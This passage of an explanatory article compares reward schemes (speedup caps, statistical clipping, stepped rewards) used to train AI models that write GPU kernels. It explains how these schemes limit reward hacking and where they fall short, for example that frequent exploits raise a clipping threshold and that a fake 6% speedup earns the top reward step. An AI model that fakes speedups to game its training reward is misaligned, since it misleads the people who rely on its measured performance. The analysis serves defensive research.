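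Dr. Kernel caps the speedup at 3 and StitchCUDA caps the whole reward at 5. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* describes a training system that caps the speedup at 3 and also clips any reward more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average of the last 100. The clipping is meant to handle abnormal timings. It would be weaker against an exploit that occurs often, because frequent high rewards raise the average and therefore the limit.

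CUDA Agent sets the reward in fixed steps instead. A wrong kernel earns −1 and a correct one earns 1. The reward rises to 2 if the kernel is more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it is also more than 5% faster than compiled PyTorch. When Dai and colleagues used the raw speedup as the reward instead, the model beat compiled PyTorch on 60.4% of tasks, down from 96.8%. These figures measure speed as judged by the system's own harness, not how often the kernels cheated.

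With a stepped reward, an exploit earns no more than a legitimate kernel that has reached the top step. But on a task where legitimate kernels can't beat PyTorch, a false speedup of 6% over both PyTorch versions raises the reward from 1 to 3.

Caps and steps also leave part of any large legitimate speedup unrewarded. In CUDA-L1, a legitimate shortcut for multiplying by a diagonal matrix ran 64 times as fast as the reference. Under Dr. Kernel, it would receive no more speedup reward than a threefold improvement. Liu and colleagues accept this because current models seldom achieve legitimate speedups above threefold on such tasks.
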